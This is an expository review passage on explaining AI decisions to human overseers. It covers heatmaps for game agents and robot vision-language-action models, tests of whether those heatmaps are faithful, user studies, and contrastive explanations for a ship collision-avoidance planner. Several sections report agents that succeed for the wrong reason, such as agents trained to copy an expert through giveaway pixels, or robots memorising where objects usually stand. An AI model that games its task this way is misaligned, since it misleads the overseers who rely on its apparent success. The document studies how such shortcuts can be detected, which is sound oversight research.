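All the maps so far colour pixels or patches, but people think in objects. Iyer and colleagues therefore painted over one whole object at a time in the game Ms. Pac-Man and measured how much the action value changed. They kept the sign of the change, so their shading shows whether an object makes an action more or less attractive, which squaring would hide. The method requires finding the objects first, which they did with a program that searches the screen for known shapes. This is easy in Ms. Pac-Man, but at sea missed detections would again be a problem, because the method can't test an object that hasn't been detected.

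### Robots that refine a whole movement

An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man picks one move from a short list. Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of these models produce a whole sequence of movements together, starting from random numbers and refining them over many steps with techniques called diffusion and flow matching. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) explains one such model, Evo-1, which refines 50 future actions in 32 steps, carries out the first 15, then takes new images and starts again.

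A heatmap for such a model has no single action score to trace back. The model also draws on the images and the instruction afresh at every refinement step, and different parts may matter at different steps. GRAF-VLA handles both problems by squaring the outputs of all the steps and adding them into one number,

φ = Σₜ ‖f(Zₜ, C, t)‖²,

where Zₜ is the unfinished movement at step t, C is the encoded input and f is the network's output. One backward pass from φ then covers all 32 steps. In each attention layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by its gradient and discards negative results, so a weight counts only if increasing it would increase φ. It averages these products over the steps and combines them with a similar map from the part of the model that reads the images and the instruction. In the published settings, that reading part gets nine-tenths of the weight in the final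 map, and the part that refines the movement gets one-tenth.

The same calculation scores each word of the instruction. For the robot's own state, such as its joint readings, GRAF-VLA multiplies each of eight numbers by its gradient, then scales the results by how much the movement part relied on the state as a whole. In one simulated task, the instruction was "Rotate the faucet clockwise". At first, the image map was weak and close to the faucet, and "faucet" was the highest-scoring word. By step 15, the map was bright on the gripper and the faucet's handle, and "clockwise" scored highest. A single state reading dominated throughout. An overseer could at least see that the robot was responding to the right object and the right part of the instruction.

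An overseer can't tell from the colours whether the picture or the instruction mattered more, because GRAF-VLA scales the image scores and the word scores separately. The method is also poor at detecting influences on the direction of the outputs, because φ measures their size. If part of the image decides whether the arm goes left or right, but the outputs are equally large either way, that part may get little colour.

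In both examples that Agrawal and colleagues show, the heatmap highlights corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. They attribute this to a known tendency of this type of image network to store information about the whole scene in patches with little detail. If so, the scores are correct but the heatmap is still misleading, because the information in a highlighted patch is not about that part of the image. The researchers want heatmaps because a robot may be relying on a support fixture or the lighting instead of the object it is supposed to grasp. That robot could also produce a bright patch in an irrelevant part of the image, and an overseer could not tell it from a harmless one. Agrawal and colleagues tested the maps by masking parts of the image in two simulators, but not on people.

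### What people learn from heatmaps

The best argument for showing people heatmaps is that they can expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately created such agents by training them to copy an expert player and adding a row of pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents got the same pixels with random values, so they had to learn from the game. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the difference was obvious on the heatmaps.

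They then showed 31 students videos of a control agent and a cheating agent playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% without heatmaps to 58.1% with them, while the share choosing the cheating agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. Without heatmaps, 67.7% said the cheating agent relied mainly on the ball. After seeing the heatmaps, the same share said it relied mainly on the giveaway pixels.

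This is encouraging, but the first change amounts to seven people out of 31. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The cheat was also about as easy to spot as possible, since it showed up as a bright patch on a strip of the screen where nothing happens, yet 13 of the 31 people still did not pick the right agent.

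Predicting what a system will do next is harder. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw screenshots of the last moments, and half saw object heatmaps of them. There was no real difference in accuracy, with the heatmap group predicting 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%. But the results varied widely between some clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could go left towards a cherry or down towards some dots. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might, while 60% of the heatmap group correctly said it would go down. The heatmaps seem to have helped when the agent's priorities differed from a human player's, which is when an overseer most needs help, but one clip isn't enough to establish this pattern.

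*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared heatmaps with reward bars, which split the value of an action into the kinds of reward the agent expects from it, such as a large gain from destroying an enemy fort and a small loss from damage to a city. In the study, 124 students who had never taken an AI course watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four quarters of a map. One group saw only the game, a second also saw heatmaps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did along with their group's explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

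The group that saw both heatmaps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither display alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and heatmaps a doubtful one (p = 0.086). The displays also drew attention to different things. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen heatmaps. All eight who noticed a fault in its estimates had seen reward bars. The fault was that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training. A heatmap could have shown which objects affected that estimate, but not that the estimate was absurd.

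The tutorial may also have given participants the wrong idea of a heatmap. It described the heatmap as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which suggests a record of what the agent looked at. The colours showed how much the agent's estimates would change if an object were different.

None of the displays made people reliably better at predicting the agent's attacks. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. Having both displays also slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from each display alone, and that group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) still found no significant difference between the groups when they reanalysed the data in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, giving partial credit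 according to how highly the agent rated each guess. The original scoring had been a possible explanation for the poor predictions, because it counted a guess at the agent's second choice as no better than a guess at its last.

Reward bars have done better in later work. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report experiments with 127 and 159 people in which the bars helped participants identify agents' top priorities. They had expected this partly because an earlier study that combined heatmaps with selected clips found that the heatmaps helped little. They concede that their task may have suited the bars too well. It did, because the bars come close to stating an agent's priorities.

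Some researchers avoid the difficulty by asking the easier question of whether a heatmap seems reasonable to people. Participants in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) answered yes or no to whether each heatmap from three games was reasonable and matched their own understanding. A heatmap can pass this test by highlighting what a person would have looked at, even if something else influenced the agent, while an accurate heatmap of a cheating agent should fail.

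In a chess experiment, some heatmaps helped people and others made them do much worse. Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level players 15 puzzles, some with a heatmap and some without. Players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with a SARFA map. They solved only 40.8% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, apparently because the colours drew them to irrelevant pieces. They solved 24.6% with maps based on Iyer and colleagues' formula, although the paper's text contradicts this figure by describing these maps as slightly better than none. The SARFA result may not carry over to oversight, because the maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of the players, so a good map was in effect a hint at the right answer. An overseer also has to deal with wrong moves, and a map that highlights the pieces behind a blunder just as clearly could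 make the blunder easier to accept.

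## Whether a heatmap shows the real cause of an action

Suppose the heatmap on the officer's screen is bright over the oncoming vessel as the ship turns to starboard. The officer could conclude that the network processed that part of the image. A stronger conclusion is that the turn depended on that part, and a still stronger one is that the network recognised a vessel there and would react the same way to another vessel elsewhere. People easily move from one conclusion to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

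### Processing, dependence and recognition

Researchers can most easily show that a network processes a piece of information. Attention weights are evidence of this, and so is a successful probe, a small extra model trained to read something like an object's position from the network's internal numbers. But *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither shows that the action depends on that information.

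Attention can also look wrong when the robot is doing well. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model called π0.5 on four precise jobs, such as pushing a hose into an opening less than half a millimetre wider than the hose. Only 16.3% of the model's attention fell on regions that people had marked as relevant, yet it succeeded in 77% of attempts. Either the robot was using other parts of the image or attention weights are a poor guide to what it was using, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

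A robot's action can depend on an object in the image even if the robot has not recognised that object. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten versions of robot models on simulated tasks such as picking up groceries. Adding distracting objects barely lowered the success of five of them, which suggested that they could pick out the right object. But success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object, and they concluded that the models had memorised where it usually stood. They also changed some instructions while keeping the scene the same, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original object. A heatmap for such a robot could correctly show that its action depended on the area containing the soup, although the robot was responding to whatever stood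 in the soup's usual place.

### Turning a story into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used heatmaps as evidence about game-playing agents. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues criticised such explanations as unfalsifiable. For example, one claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and they could not see what observation would prove this false.

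"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends writing each claim about a heatmap in a fixed form that names the bright objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. The experimenter then changes the game and checks whether the prediction holds. The paper's experiments used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can move bricks or enemies and let the game draw the new screen. A screen altered this way is at least a valid one, whereas blurring a patch creates a picture the game would never produce, so the network's reaction to it may reveal little about normal play.

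The best known of their three cases comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The heatmap is bright over the tunnel, which suggests that they have learned to aim there. If so, the heatmap should stay bright over the tunnel wherever it is. But it dimmed there when the researchers slid the wall to the left and brightened when they slid it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern.

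In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright in the heatmap as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, the researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse under all four changes, to differing degrees and usually because it died early. However, the brightness over the score hardly differed from a normal game, and the loss of reward correlated weakly with the change in brightness, at 0.04 to 0.27.

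Enemies in Amidar also seemed, by eye, to become brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no such pattern. One of the five enemies had a weak correlation between distance and brightness in the expected direction (−0.28), which shrank to −0.03 when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

These results undermine the heatmaps but are less conclusive about the agents. The tunnel and enemy tests checked whether the heatmap changed as the proposed explanation implied, not whether the agent's play did. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides of the screen even if the heatmap is bright on only one. Only the score test measured behaviour. The heatmap was partly right in that test, since the agent did depend on the score, but it did not show how much a change in the score would harm the agent's play.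 All three cases also come from agents trained with one algorithm on two games.

### Hiding what the map ranks highest

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the action. The usual test is to hide the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and compare the drop in performance with the drop from hiding the same number of regions at random. The reverse test is to show the system only the highest-ranked regions and check whether it can still do its job.

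Agrawal and colleagues ran both tests on their robot heatmaps, and let the robot act on the altered images for the whole task. Across 50 simulated tasks from the Meta-World collection, hiding the top-ranked tenth of the image patches cut the success rate to 18.8%, compared with 65.8% when a random tenth was hidden. With only the top tenth visible, the robot succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a random tenth. This is good evidence that the robot's actions depended on the regions highlighted in the heatmaps.

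Agrawal and colleagues' method did not always beat a simple map of attention weights. On Meta-World, hiding the top tenth by early-layer attention left success at 35.4%, so the attention map had missed more of what mattered than the new method had. On a second collection, LIBERO, the attention map did better, with success falling to 41.5% against 59.5% for the new method. The attention map was slightly better even on Meta-World when they measured how much the planned movement changed at a single moment, without letting the robot carry out the altered plan. Apparently, hiding the region that most affects the next movement is not always the most likely to make the task fail.

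### Random masks and the Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues designed their Interventional Significance Score to measure dependence by hiding many patches at once in random combinations. The steps below calculate the score for one moment of a robot's task.

1. Record the action a* that the model chooses for the original images.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each patch with probability p and hides the others.
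3. Fill the hidden patches from a blurred copy of the images, and run the model again to get a new action â.
4. Calculate the squared change δ = ‖â − a*‖², and add it to the total of every patch that this mask hid.
5. Repeat for N masks, then divide each patch's total by N(1 − p), the number of masks that should hide it on average.

In symbols, the score of patch i is

ISSᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) δₖ,

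where mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k keeps the patch and 0 if it hides it. The score estimates the average change in the action when that patch is hidden and chance decides what happens to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks instead of hiding each patch in turn, which would take 768 runs because their robot has three cameras with 256 patches each. Scoring one moment still took 5.2 seconds, about 66 times as long as choosing an action, and they recommend the score for checks before deployment or afterwards. They also acknowledge that the score can be misleading when several movements would work. If an arm can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a mask that switches it from left to right will give the hidden patches a large score, even though the task would have succeeded either way.

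The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of a heatmap's highest-scoring patches that fall outside the robot and the objects and surfaces the task needs. These patches might cover wall colours, reflections or unrelated objects. If 30 of the 100 highest-scoring patches lie on the wall behind the table, the ratio is 0.3. A simulator supplies exact outlines of the robot and the relevant objects and surfaces. In a real workshop, another program would have to draw them, and its mistakes would affect the ratio.

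The researchers compared the ratio with success on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which had been part of π0.5's training. The robot succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 24% at the new ones. Across all the tasks, success tended to be lower when the ratio was higher (correlation −0.77). This correlation is strong, but it is limited evidence that the ratio predicts failure. It pools familiar and new tasks, so the ratio may partly reflect a task's unfamiliarity, which a developer already knows about. The researchers also tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. A better test would fix the cut-off in advance and check whether the ratio predicts which new tasks the robot will fail.

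The researchers compared the score with attention maps by altering irrelevant parts of the scene in three ways across 1,000 recorded episodes. A good map should change a lot when the alteration changes the action a lot. The correlations between the change in the map and the change in the action were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the new score, against 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. The new score had an advantage because it is built from changes in the action. Even so, the attention maps were worse at showing what affects the action, which is what an overseer would want to learn from a heatmap.

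### Robots that move much the same without images

Zhang and colleagues took up this work partly because of reports that some robot models produce a similar course of actions even when the images are completely masked. They cite Fei and colleagues among others, but in that study success depended on which cameras were blacked out. Success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the camera that views the whole scene was blacked out and the robot's wrist camera was left working.

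The findings are compatible because a robot can follow roughly its usual path and still close its gripper a few centimetres from the object. *MaskVLA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that robot models overfit severely to particular trajectories when fine-tuned on limited data.

A heatmap that shows only relative influence can make an unimportant part of the image look important. The method of Agrawal and colleagues, for example, scales its image scores so that they always add up to 1. If a robot is mostly replaying a memorised movement, no patch of the image has much influence, but one will still rank highest and may look just as bright as a patch that controls the arm. A simple remedy would be to show beside the map how much the action changes when the whole image is hidden. The overseer would then know not to read much into the colours when that number is small.

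### Two cues, either of which is enough

Redundant inputs can make even a careful test misleading. Suppose a ship has two cameras that both show an oncoming vessel, and its network turns to starboard if the vessel is visible in either. Hiding the vessel in one camera changes nothing, but hiding it in both makes the ship hold its course, which we can count as a squared change of 8 in the action.

A map made by hiding one region at a time therefore gives both regions a score of 0 and is blank. An officer could conclude that the ship had not responded to the vessel, even though the vessel was the entire reason for the turn.

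Random masks do better because some of them hide the vessel in both cameras. Suppose each mask hides each region with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Of the masks that hide the vessel in camera A, half also hide it in camera B and produce the change of 8, while the other half produce no change. The average is 4, so each view of the vessel gets a score of half the full change.

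| Method | Vessel in camera A | Vessel in camera B | Empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Random masks, minus the average over all masks | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The empty sky scores 2 because a quarter of the masks that hide it happen to hide both views of the vessel. Subtracting the average does not change the ranking of the patches, so Zhang and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary. But people look at colours rather than rankings, and without the subtraction the sky would appear half as bright as the vessel. The contrast also depends on how much each mask hides. If masks hide 30% of the regions, the vessel scores 2.4 and the sky 0.72. If they hide 70%, the scores are 5.6 and 3.92, and the vessel stands out much less. Zhang and colleagues settled on p = 0.3, but they define p as the chance of keeping a patch in their algorithm and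 call it the mask ratio in their results, so it is hard to tell whether their masks hide 30% or 70% of the patches.

Neither map shows that one view would have been enough. To find out, someone has to hide each view separately and then both together. 768 patches make 294,528 pairs to test, while ten labelled objects make only 45, which is a good reason to test whole objects where a system can outline them.

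This is a realistic worry for robots with several cameras. In Fei and colleagues' work, the wrist camera was often enough by itself. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a second camera may explain why the exact ranking of patches mattered less on LIBERO. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that a region's relevance depends on what else is visible.

### Effects that unfold over a whole task

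All the scores so far, apart from Agrawal and colleagues' full runs, cover only the next action. But a small error in reaching for a cup may leave the gripper where it can't recover, while a large one may not matter because the robot looks again and corrects itself.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) instead measured an input's importance by its effect on the outcome of the task. They started with a successful run and split it into phases wherever the robot's movement changed markedly. The robot had four inputs: a camera on the scene, a camera on its wrist, readings of its own position, and the written instruction. To test an input, they replaced it during one phase with something uninformative, such as an average image or a blank instruction, and ran the whole task again from the start. The robot then had to act in whatever situation the earlier changes had created.

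Replacing one input in one phase at a time would cause the two-cue problem again. Kim and Park therefore began with everything replaced, restored the inputs one by one in random order, and measured how much each restoration raised the success rate. They averaged these increases over 128 random orders. The average estimates the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among contributors from game theory.

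The most important input changed from one phase to the next in 25 of 30 simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. Kim and Park replaced the inputs that their method ranked highest, from the top one to the top five, and combined the resulting losses of success into one score. Their ranking scored 0.81, against 0.78 for hiding one input at a time, 0.67 for a ranking by immediate change in the action and 0.28 for a random ranking. All the methods did poorly on a second test, in which the robot had to work with only the top-ranked inputs. Hiding one input at a time did much worse than Kim and Park's method on this test (0.017 against 0.104), as would be expected if it assigns no importance to inputs that can substitute for each other.

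They also looked for two-cue effects between phases. Among pairs that appeared redundant, the later input raised the success rate by 8.2 percentage points when the earlier one was missing, but by only 2.5 when it was present. This gap is partly due to how the pairs were selected, because the researchers counted a pair as redundant if the later input helped more without the earlier one. In fresh runs on the strongest of these pairs, the effect persisted on average but was less consistent from pair to pair.

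Kim and Park also found that later inputs often allowed the task to succeed without returning the robot arm to its original path, so a deviation on an overseer's screen did not by itself mean the task would fail. They studied one model in simulation and began only from successful runs, which leaves out the failures that overseers most need to understand. Their method shows which input mattered and when, but not where in the image to look.

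### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues would keep heatmaps as exploratory tools, which suggest what to test. A developer who sees a bright patch in an unexpected place can use it to choose which of many possible experiments to run first. If the patch is misleading, the developer wastes only one experiment.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a good example, and partly a reply to their criticism. The researchers added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, averaged it over a fixed set of images, and repeated this throughout training. In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms at first developed similarly, with relevance shifting from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, but they later diverged. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for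 A2C and PPO. QR-DQN earned about as many points as A2C and PPO, so no one could have detected its reliance on the bricks from the final scores.

To test what the heatmaps suggested, the researchers changed the bricks' colour. DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO agents carried on as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above affected none of the agents. The heatmaps had correctly identified which agents depended on the bricks. The experiment also shows that these agents did not recognise bricks as a person does, because a person would still recognise them in another colour.

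In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the heatmaps showed that agents gave this ball some weight, and behavioural trials confirmed that they sometimes went after it. A test with a simulated human arm was less conclusive. Agents that had to press buttons in fixed positions relied heavily on sensing their joint positions, which the researchers suspected was a kind of muscle memory. Agents trained with moving buttons gave significantly more weight to seeing them. This fits the suspicion, but a direct test would have moved the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones.

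Zhu and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They blurred image regions to find which ones a robot's actions depended on, then trained the robot to direct more of its attention there. The share of attention on relevant regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, and success on the four tasks with a real robot rose from 77% to 91.5%. Zhu and colleagues warn that blurring estimates relevance rather than strong causal effects, because blurred images differ from those in training, but the estimates were evidently good enough to be useful for training the robot.

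Developers achieved these successes, and they could retrain the system or rerun it with the bricks recoloured. The officer on the bridge can't move the oncoming vessel to see whether the bright patch follows it. A bright patch in an odd place, such as on empty water, can still be a reason to check the radar or take over. A bright patch on the vessel is weaker evidence that the system is working properly, because the officer would see the same patch if the network were reacting to any dark shape in that part of the image.

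## Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

A heatmap may correctly show that a turn depended on the oncoming vessel, but it doesn't show the officer why the ship should turn rather than slow down. The planned route on the chart doesn't show this either. A 12-degree turn looks the same there whether every other manoeuvre would have ended in a collision or a smaller turn would have been nearly as good.

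A contrastive explanation tells the overseer why a system took one action (the fact) rather than another (the foil). Naming a foil shortens the answer because the explanation can leave out whatever the two options share. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, including that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had a card, and it prefers using its own.

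### A reason taken from the planner's costs

The ship planner that Jose and colleagues used is well suited to such comparisons because it already scores every candidate route on the same seven costs and adds them up:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ),

where S is the traffic situation, τ is a route and each f is one cost. The display compares the proposed route, which has the lowest total, with two foils. One is the original route, which the ship would follow if it did nothing. For the other, the researchers pick a kind of manoeuvre, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a course closer to the original, and the software finds the cheapest candidate of that kind. Simply taking the route with the second-lowest total could produce a pointless comparison between two almost identical turns.

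For each foil, the software subtracts each of the proposed route's costs from the foil's corresponding cost and displays the cost on which the proposed route saves the most. The costs in this example are invented, and only three of the seven appear.

| Route | Collision risk | Rule breaking | Course deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen route | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Original route | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
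| Saving from the chosen route | 38 | 10 | −8 | 40 |

The largest saving is 38, so the display shows collision risk as the reason. An officer can't do much with that number, so the software converts it to the closest point of approach and puts that in a ready-made sentence. The officer might read that the turn would leave 0.5 nautical miles between the ships instead of 0.1. If the largest saving had been in rule breaking, the display would have shown the number of the collision regulation.

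The chosen route is worse on course deviation. The explanation omits this, but the officer can see it on the chart, where the chosen route is white, the alternative is orange and the original is a faint red line. A table beside the chart lists the course and speed for all three, with each explanation in a tinted box underneath.

The explanation also leaves out how close the decision was. Suppose the second foil is a smaller turn with costs of 7, 0 and 4. Its total is 11, only one more than the chosen route's. The largest saving is again in collision risk, so the officer sees the same kind of reason as before. An officer who knew how close the totals were might reasonably prefer the smaller turn.

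A more serious problem is that the method gives a reason for the proposal even when the proposal is bad. Since the planner picks the lowest total cost, any foil must be worse on at least one cost, unless all its costs are identical. It would help to show the strongest point against the proposal as well. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, did this in software that recommends exercise. The explanation for a woman who wants strength and flexibility recommends pilates, but includes the point that resistance training may build more muscle.

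### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tried the display on four experienced officers with management-level certificates. Each officer watched videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the videos. All four accepted the proposals in both single-vessel encounters. Three declined in the third encounter, where two vessels were coming head-on, and one declined in the fourth.

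The three officers who declined in the third encounter wanted to contact the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The planner penalises breaking a rule and cannot represent an agreement made over the radio. The officers could see the alternative and disagree with the planner's assessment of it, which is a good use of a contrastive explanation. But they might have declined without the explanation. The fourth officer said that the comparison helped them decide to accept.

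The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the drawn route made the reason obvious. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, which seems sensible, although an officer who wrongly thinks an encounter is simple won't ask for one.

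This early trial can't show whether the explanations improved decisions, because all four officers had explanations in every encounter and the researchers did not score the officers' choices as right or wrong. The researchers acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings. They also handpicked the kinds of alternative a seafarer would be likely to consider, which nobody could do for every encounter on a working ship.

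The simulated planner knew the exact position of every other vessel, and these vessels held straight courses. At sea, the planner would leave any vessel that the sensors missed out of its calculation of each route's collision cost. The display could then recommend a turn towards that vessel and give a greater passing distance as the reason.

### Rules that imitate a learned policy

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no named costs to compare. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) address this by training a simpler model to copy the network's policy. Their program, PolicyExplainer, lists the situations the system can face and the action it would take in each, then fits a decision tree to the list. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "does the robot have room for fewer than two boxes?", that ends in an action. The trees matched the policies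 in at least 99% of situations.

To answer "why?", PolicyExplainer shows the decision-tree tests that led to the action. For "why not?", it finds the most similar situation in which the policy would take the alternative action, and shows the tests for both. It measures similarity as the straight-line distance between situations, treating their features as coordinates. For "when?", it shows the three paths through the tree that lead to the action in the most situations. Each answer appears as a coloured band running through the relevant features, and in a why-not answer the band forks where the two actions need different values.

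One example is a warehouse robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to carry one at a time. While holding a box, it reaches another and moves on without picking it up. The why-not answer shows that the robot moves on when it has room for one more box, but picks a box up in a similar situation when it has room for two. The answer to "when does it pick up a box?" shows that it does so only when it is carrying nothing. These answers show an overseer what the robot does, but not whether this behaviour is intentional or a fault in training, or what would happen if the robot took the second box.

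Ten computer science students found these pictures easier to understand than text explanations from an earlier method. They spent an average of 58.5 seconds on why-not questions with the pictures and 86.9 seconds with the text, excluding text trials that some students abandoned. Even 58.5 seconds is slow for someone supervising a moving vehicle. Three HIV researchers also correctly interpreted explanations of drug recommendations, and one said that the why-not question "makes us think and check about the other possibilities". But neither group had to identify wrong recommendations.

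The method also works only when people can describe situations with a few readable features. The robot's world had 10,368 possible situations, described by five features. Mishra and colleagues left out systems that work from images, so their method would not yet help with a ship that steers by camera.

### Maps of expected future states

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, tried to show what a system expects to happen after each action. Their "belief map" gives every state, meaning every situation the system could be in, a number for how often the system expects to visit it. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do in an action value. Subtracting the foil's map from the chosen action's map gives a contrastive picture:

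G(s, a, b) = H(s, a) − H(s, b),

where s is the current state, a is the chosen action, b is the foil and H is the map for an action. Positive areas are places the system expects to visit more after the chosen action, and negative areas are places it expects to visit more after the foil.

Developers can't always work out these maps from the action values afterwards. Suppose a ship can pass north or south of an island, and both routes take equally long and earn the same reward. The value of sailing ahead is the same whichever way the ship will go, so developers can't tell the route from the value alone. Yau and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer observed that the counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible. That is still enough to rule out a method that works for every system.

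Their solution is to learn the map and the action value together. When the system takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, training makes two updates:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

H(s, a) ← (1 − α)H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how far each experience changes the old estimate, γ discounts future rewards, and a′ is the action with the highest value in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying every map entry in the second update by its reward and adding the results gives the first update. If the maps and action values all start at zero, the reward-weighted sum of each map therefore always equals the corresponding action value.

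The taxi example in Yau and colleagues' supplement shows why this is useful. In one situation, the taxi's values for going south and west were 14.9908 and 14.9858. A reader can learn almost nothing from these numbers about how the two futures differ, but the maps show the taxi's expected movements after each action.

In another task, an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Two agents trained by different methods gave opposite explanations in the same state. One agent's map showed that moving left risked heading for the edge, while the other's showed that moving right did. Both could be correct, because each map shows what would happen if its own agent kept control afterwards. An overseer who plans to take over therefore can't assume that the alternative action would turn out as the map shows.

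The maps can also be hard to read because a faint area can mean either that the system is unlikely to go there or that it will go there late. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a visit that is certain to happen in 20 steps appears as bright as a 12% chance of an immediate visit. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, keeps time separate by training agents to predict the expected reward at each future step. Developers can retrain existing agents this way and plot the difference in expected reward between two actions over time, although the plot doesn't show where the system would go.

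The size of the maps is another obstacle. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, which gives 3,000 action values. Giving each value a map with even one entry per state would require 1.5 million numbers. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network to produce the maps, but these are fuzzier and not guaranteed to match the action values exactly.

The NeurIPS reviewer also asked why developers shouldn't run the policy forward in a simulator and record where it goes. A simulation shows what would happen in the simulator, while the map shows the predictions the system learned in training, including its mistakes. The reviewer accepted that this difference could matter but wanted evidence from realistic cases. Another reviewer wanted evidence that the maps were useful to their intended audience.

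Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, simulated what would happen if a car on a motorway took its second-best action and then followed its policy for a few steps. They drew the result as a red rectangle moving away from the real car. In two studies, participants used these clips, reward bars or both to work out how much weight the car gave to speed, changing lanes and keeping right. They did better with both displays than with either alone.

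### Who should choose the foil

A weak foil can make almost any proposal look good. In the invented example, the original route has a cost of 50, so any turn that avoided the oncoming vessel would look better. The second-best action is a stricter comparison, but it may not be the alternative the overseer had in mind.

Winikoff found a likely example of such a mismatch in a study with 104 usable responses. A robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because this was true either way. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because they had not been expecting a toss. Across the study, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but not significantly more than no explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

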